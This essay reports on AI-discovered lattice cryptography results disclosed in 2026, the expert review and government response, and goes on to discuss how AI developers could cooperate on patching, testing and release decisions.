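On 16 November Anthropic sent several cryptographers four papers' worth of lattice results that unreleased Claude models had found. It also gave drafts to the American government. The cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which has 21 members and advises on how to disclose a break in an encryption method. Some of them helped design lattice encryption, so they know it extremely well but also have a stake in its reputation.

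Anthropic published the papers on 30 November, and the reviewers published their verdict the same day. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits patterns in structured lattices. The number of steps in an attack can be written as 2 raised to some exponent. In the best earlier quantum attacks, the exponent grows roughly in proportion to *n*, the size of each repeating component. In Anthropic's attack, it grows with the square of the logarithm of *n*, if the number of components stays the same. When *n* doubles from 256 to 512, the exponent roughly doubles in the earlier attacks but rises by only about 27% in the new one.

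At the sizes people use, however, the new attack is much slower than the old ones. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer would be far too few to break the smallest keys in either standard. NIST's standards also gain strength by adding components while *n* stays at 256, so they don't grow in the way that would favour the attack. Anthropic concluded that the algorithm threatened no system in use but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The reviewers expect somebody to improve the attack soon but don't know whether any improvement will matter in practice.

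The other three papers increased confidence in unstructured lattices, according to Anthropic's announcement, which ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces. Such results help defenders decide what to switch to. The reviewers want AI companies to share more of them, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each attempt. Without that record, nobody can tell a strong method from one that AI models have hardly tested.

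Word of the confidential two-week review got out before it ended. Knodel (2026) recalls in *How to Respond Not if but When* that Nature published a story on 26 November speculating about a devastating breakthrough. According to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, speculation grew on 29 November when an Anthropic engineer drew attention to the new review group. An organiser of a cryptography workshop at MIT then changed the title of a session about "the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". People online concluded that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, an older encryption method that banks and websites use widely. Elon Musk said he had heard this from a few people, and Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into it.

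No company had claimed to have broken RSA-2048, and Anthropic's papers did not concern RSA. Knodel would have preferred everyone to wait for the disclosure, but that is a lot to expect once people can see a website for an announcement without knowing what will be announced. It would probably have been wiser to announce the group and its verdict together, or to set up the group months earlier, when nobody had a reason to wonder about it.

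On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that leading AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting some current encryption systems. The agency said the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, present "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information (ABC News, *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). On the same day, the NSA and two other American cybersecurity bodies said jointly that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

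The statements differ in tone, but both can be true. Attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them later, so a threat can be significant without being immediate. The joint wording is also consistent with a danger that is immediate for a few systems, or widespread but some years away. Officials repeated the more reassuring statement when they met the accord's signatories the next day.

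Nobody outside the briefings can be certain what the government was warning about. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, write that it was unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's research. There are three reasons to suspect that it referred to something more. The NSA wrote of companies in the plural. Its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged but told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several other methods, including some that secure websites, software and cryptocurrencies. Two days after Anthropic published its papers, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details.

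None of this proves that another break exists. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken the methods on its list, and it had never approved them for those networks. A second line of research on lattices was already public. The review group mentions recent attacks that run on ordinary computers and build on an OpenAI result in the theory of computation. The government may have been referring to both companies' published work or to something that remains secret.

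On 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle published a joint statement supporting the government's guidance. They urged organisations to adopt NIST's new standards as soon as possible and promised to help. ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) reports that the American authorities considered it the duty of industry and government to upgrade together.

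The recommendation to adopt the lattice standards came in the same week that Anthropic lowered its confidence in them, but adopting them is still safer than waiting. A quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break today's methods than to break the new ones with Anthropic's algorithm. The reviewers recommend choosing the highest security level that each system can support, and combining methods that rest on different mathematics so that if one fails, the other still protects the message. They also want systems built so that owners can replace an encryption method quickly.

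The upgrade will still take years. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that American agencies must move their most important systems to new key-agreement methods by the end of 2030 and to new digital signatures by the end of 2031. The remaining systems have until 2035. The joint call can speed this up, because the signatories run a large part of the internet and can change the default settings for everyone who uses their services.

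The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in recent weeks to suspend their research on cryptography. Lausson (2026), in *La NSA ne veut pas qu'OpenAI et Anthropic aillent trop loin*, adds that the agency reportedly wanted the companies to leave the rest of the work to it. This is press reporting, not an official announcement, and the request differs from the reviewers' advice.

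There is a reasonable case for such a request. If a model can break a cryptographic method that millions rely on, even a rumour about how it did so could help attackers before a patch is ready. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has a reason to keep some discoveries secret. If the research moved into the NSA and became secret, companies in other countries would have to replace their encryption without knowing what was wrong with it. The work would also lose the open criticism that gives cryptographers confidence in a method. A temporary delay with a fixed end, like the deadlines for disclosing software flaws, would deal with most of the danger without giving one agency permanent control.

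The response to the published algorithm was well coordinated. Specialists checked a claim that most people could not have judged, and they corrected the worst interpretations within hours. iTnews' *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption* quotes the cryptographer Bart Preneel, who called the algorithm a big theoretical result but thought it would take many more breakthroughs to become a real threat. The undisclosed discoveries are harder to assess, because organisations have to trust people who cannot share everything they know. It helps that rival companies signed the same advice, but upgrading encryption was good advice before any of these discoveries, so they gave up little by signing it.

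### What stands in the way

Lehane argued that collective safety matters more than first getting an exemption from competition law. He is probably right about threat reports. In a 2014 policy statement, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies can share technical information about cyberattacks with little legal risk, because such information is very different from prices or business plans.

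An agreement to delay products is much riskier. Customers could argue that competitors had conspired to restrict supply, and American courts can award them three times their losses. Good intentions are not a reliable defence, because judges mainly consider how an agreement affects competition. A bill by the senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. According to Kitson, it was reportedly part of a defence bill, but Congress seemed unlikely to pass AI rules before the end of 2026. The exemption, as he describes it, would not cover an agreement to slow development. Companies that want a shared limit on the pace of development therefore need the government to impose or at least approve one.

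Even where the law allows developers to cooperate, the need to protect trade secrets limits how they can do so. A detailed report of an attack may reveal how a developer trained its model, and the most convincing safety test may require access to model internals that competitors would value highly. Outside evaluators reduce this problem because they don't sell a rival model, but they often work for several developers and may unintentionally pass ideas between them.

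Governments can also stop companies from cooperating with partners they trust. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review, according to a Politico report summarised by Reuters (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The administration reportedly wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters.

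A short delay might be sensible if a new model had found flaws in American power stations. But Britain's AI Security Institute has produced some of the best public evidence about what these models can do, and a less experienced tester can't easily replace it. If the delay lasts until after release, the British results will come too late to influence the safeguards. The request also weakens the Paris text, which depends on countries sharing what their institutes learn.

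The largest gap is that some developers have not joined. All the companies in the White House Accord are American, and none of the Paris signatories that Libnanews names is Chinese. China's open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones on cyber tasks, so an American agreement to restrict a capability may hold it back for only that long. Chinese developers have joined such agreements before. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, was one of the 16 companies that promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety policies. It had reason to join because the promise required little of it and brought it recognition abroad.

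Some developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, also back these agreements. Mistral supports the Paris text, and Meta and Nvidia signed the accord. But the accord's controls work mainly inside a company. An auditor can check how Meta handles a model on its own computers, but not what a stranger does with a copy. For these developers, testing before release therefore matters far more than monitoring afterwards.

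Some kinds of cooperation between developers can do a good deal for people even in countries that will never join their agreements. For example, a Chinese phone maker can install a patch for open-source software, adopt a stronger encryption standard and read a public directory of test results without signing an agreement.

### What both sides accept

Safety-focused and accelerationist organisations can agree most easily on patching software. Faster repairs don't delay anyone's new models, and a company that relies on shared software benefits no matter who fixes it. The eight companies that supported the encryption upgrade have very different views on AI regulation, and none had to change its plans for new models.

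They mostly agree about biological screening too. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, is largely a programme for faster development with fewer rules, but it also calls for institutions that receive federal research money to buy custom DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. This mainly burdens DNA suppliers, so AI developers give up very little.

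Companies that sell closed models widely support securing model weights, the parameters that determine how a model behaves, because a thief who copies them gets both a dangerous tool and the company's most valuable product. Open-weight developers need to protect a model they intend to publish only until they have tested it. Zuckerberg thinks hostile states will probably steal closed models anyway, though he presumably would not want to make it easy for them.

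Tests before release fall in between. Accelerationists can accept a test that reveals a flaw to the developer, because the developer remains free to decide what to do, but they object when the tester can block the launch. Limits on release and on the pace of development divide the two sides because both require a company to give up sales or a lead when someone else judges that it should. In Askell and colleagues' terms, a company that obeys such a limit alone is badly exposed, and a rival that ignores it gains a large advantage.

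### Who could do what

An arrangement that starts with the common ground could look like this:

| Task | Who does it | What holds them to it |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Competing frontier developers | Competition, and law above agreed danger thresholds |
| Testing | The developer and several outside testers with access to the model's internals | Contracts at first, then law |
| Fixing | Developers for their models, software makers for their products, paid maintainers for shared code | Disclosure deadlines |
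| Paying | Frontier developers and large software companies, through a common fund | Early warnings only for members that pay |
| Deciding on release | The developer if it can withdraw the model, an outside panel if it can't | Published advice at first, then law |

Developers still test and safeguard their own models, so the division between builders and defenders is not strict. Specialists mainly repair shared software and judge whether other people's models are safe.

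The common fund addresses the problem that each company would rather let others pay. If the four developers in the earlier example split the $4 million bill for their shared library, each pays $1 million and comes out $1 million ahead. A developer that refuses still gets the patch if the others cover its share, but members can leave it out of their early warnings about new threats. They should use that penalty carefully, because it also exposes that developer's customers. The fund should spend more on repairs than on searching, since maintainers already have a backlog of thousands of AI-found flaws.

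Outside testers should come from more than one organisation, since several of the accidents in 2026 involved the same contractor. A panel that decides by majority also makes fewer mistakes than one in which any single tester can block a model. Suppose three testers each misjudge a model 10% of the time, independently. If any one of them can block a release, they will wrongly block 27% of safe models. If two have to agree, they will wrongly block only 2.8% of safe models and wrongly clear 2.8% of dangerous ones. Testers who use the same methods will make some of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

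A panel should decide only on releases that nobody can undo, mainly open-weight models above an agreed level of danger. A company that offers a model as an online service can start with a few vetted customers, watch what happens and withdraw the model if necessary. Accelerationists would still object to the panel, and competition law makes it unwise for developers to create one with binding powers by themselves. Developers could begin with an advisory panel. Each developer would publish the panel's opinion before an open release and explain any decision to ignore it. Lawmakers would then have a record of how often the panel was right before they decided whether to make its judgements binding.
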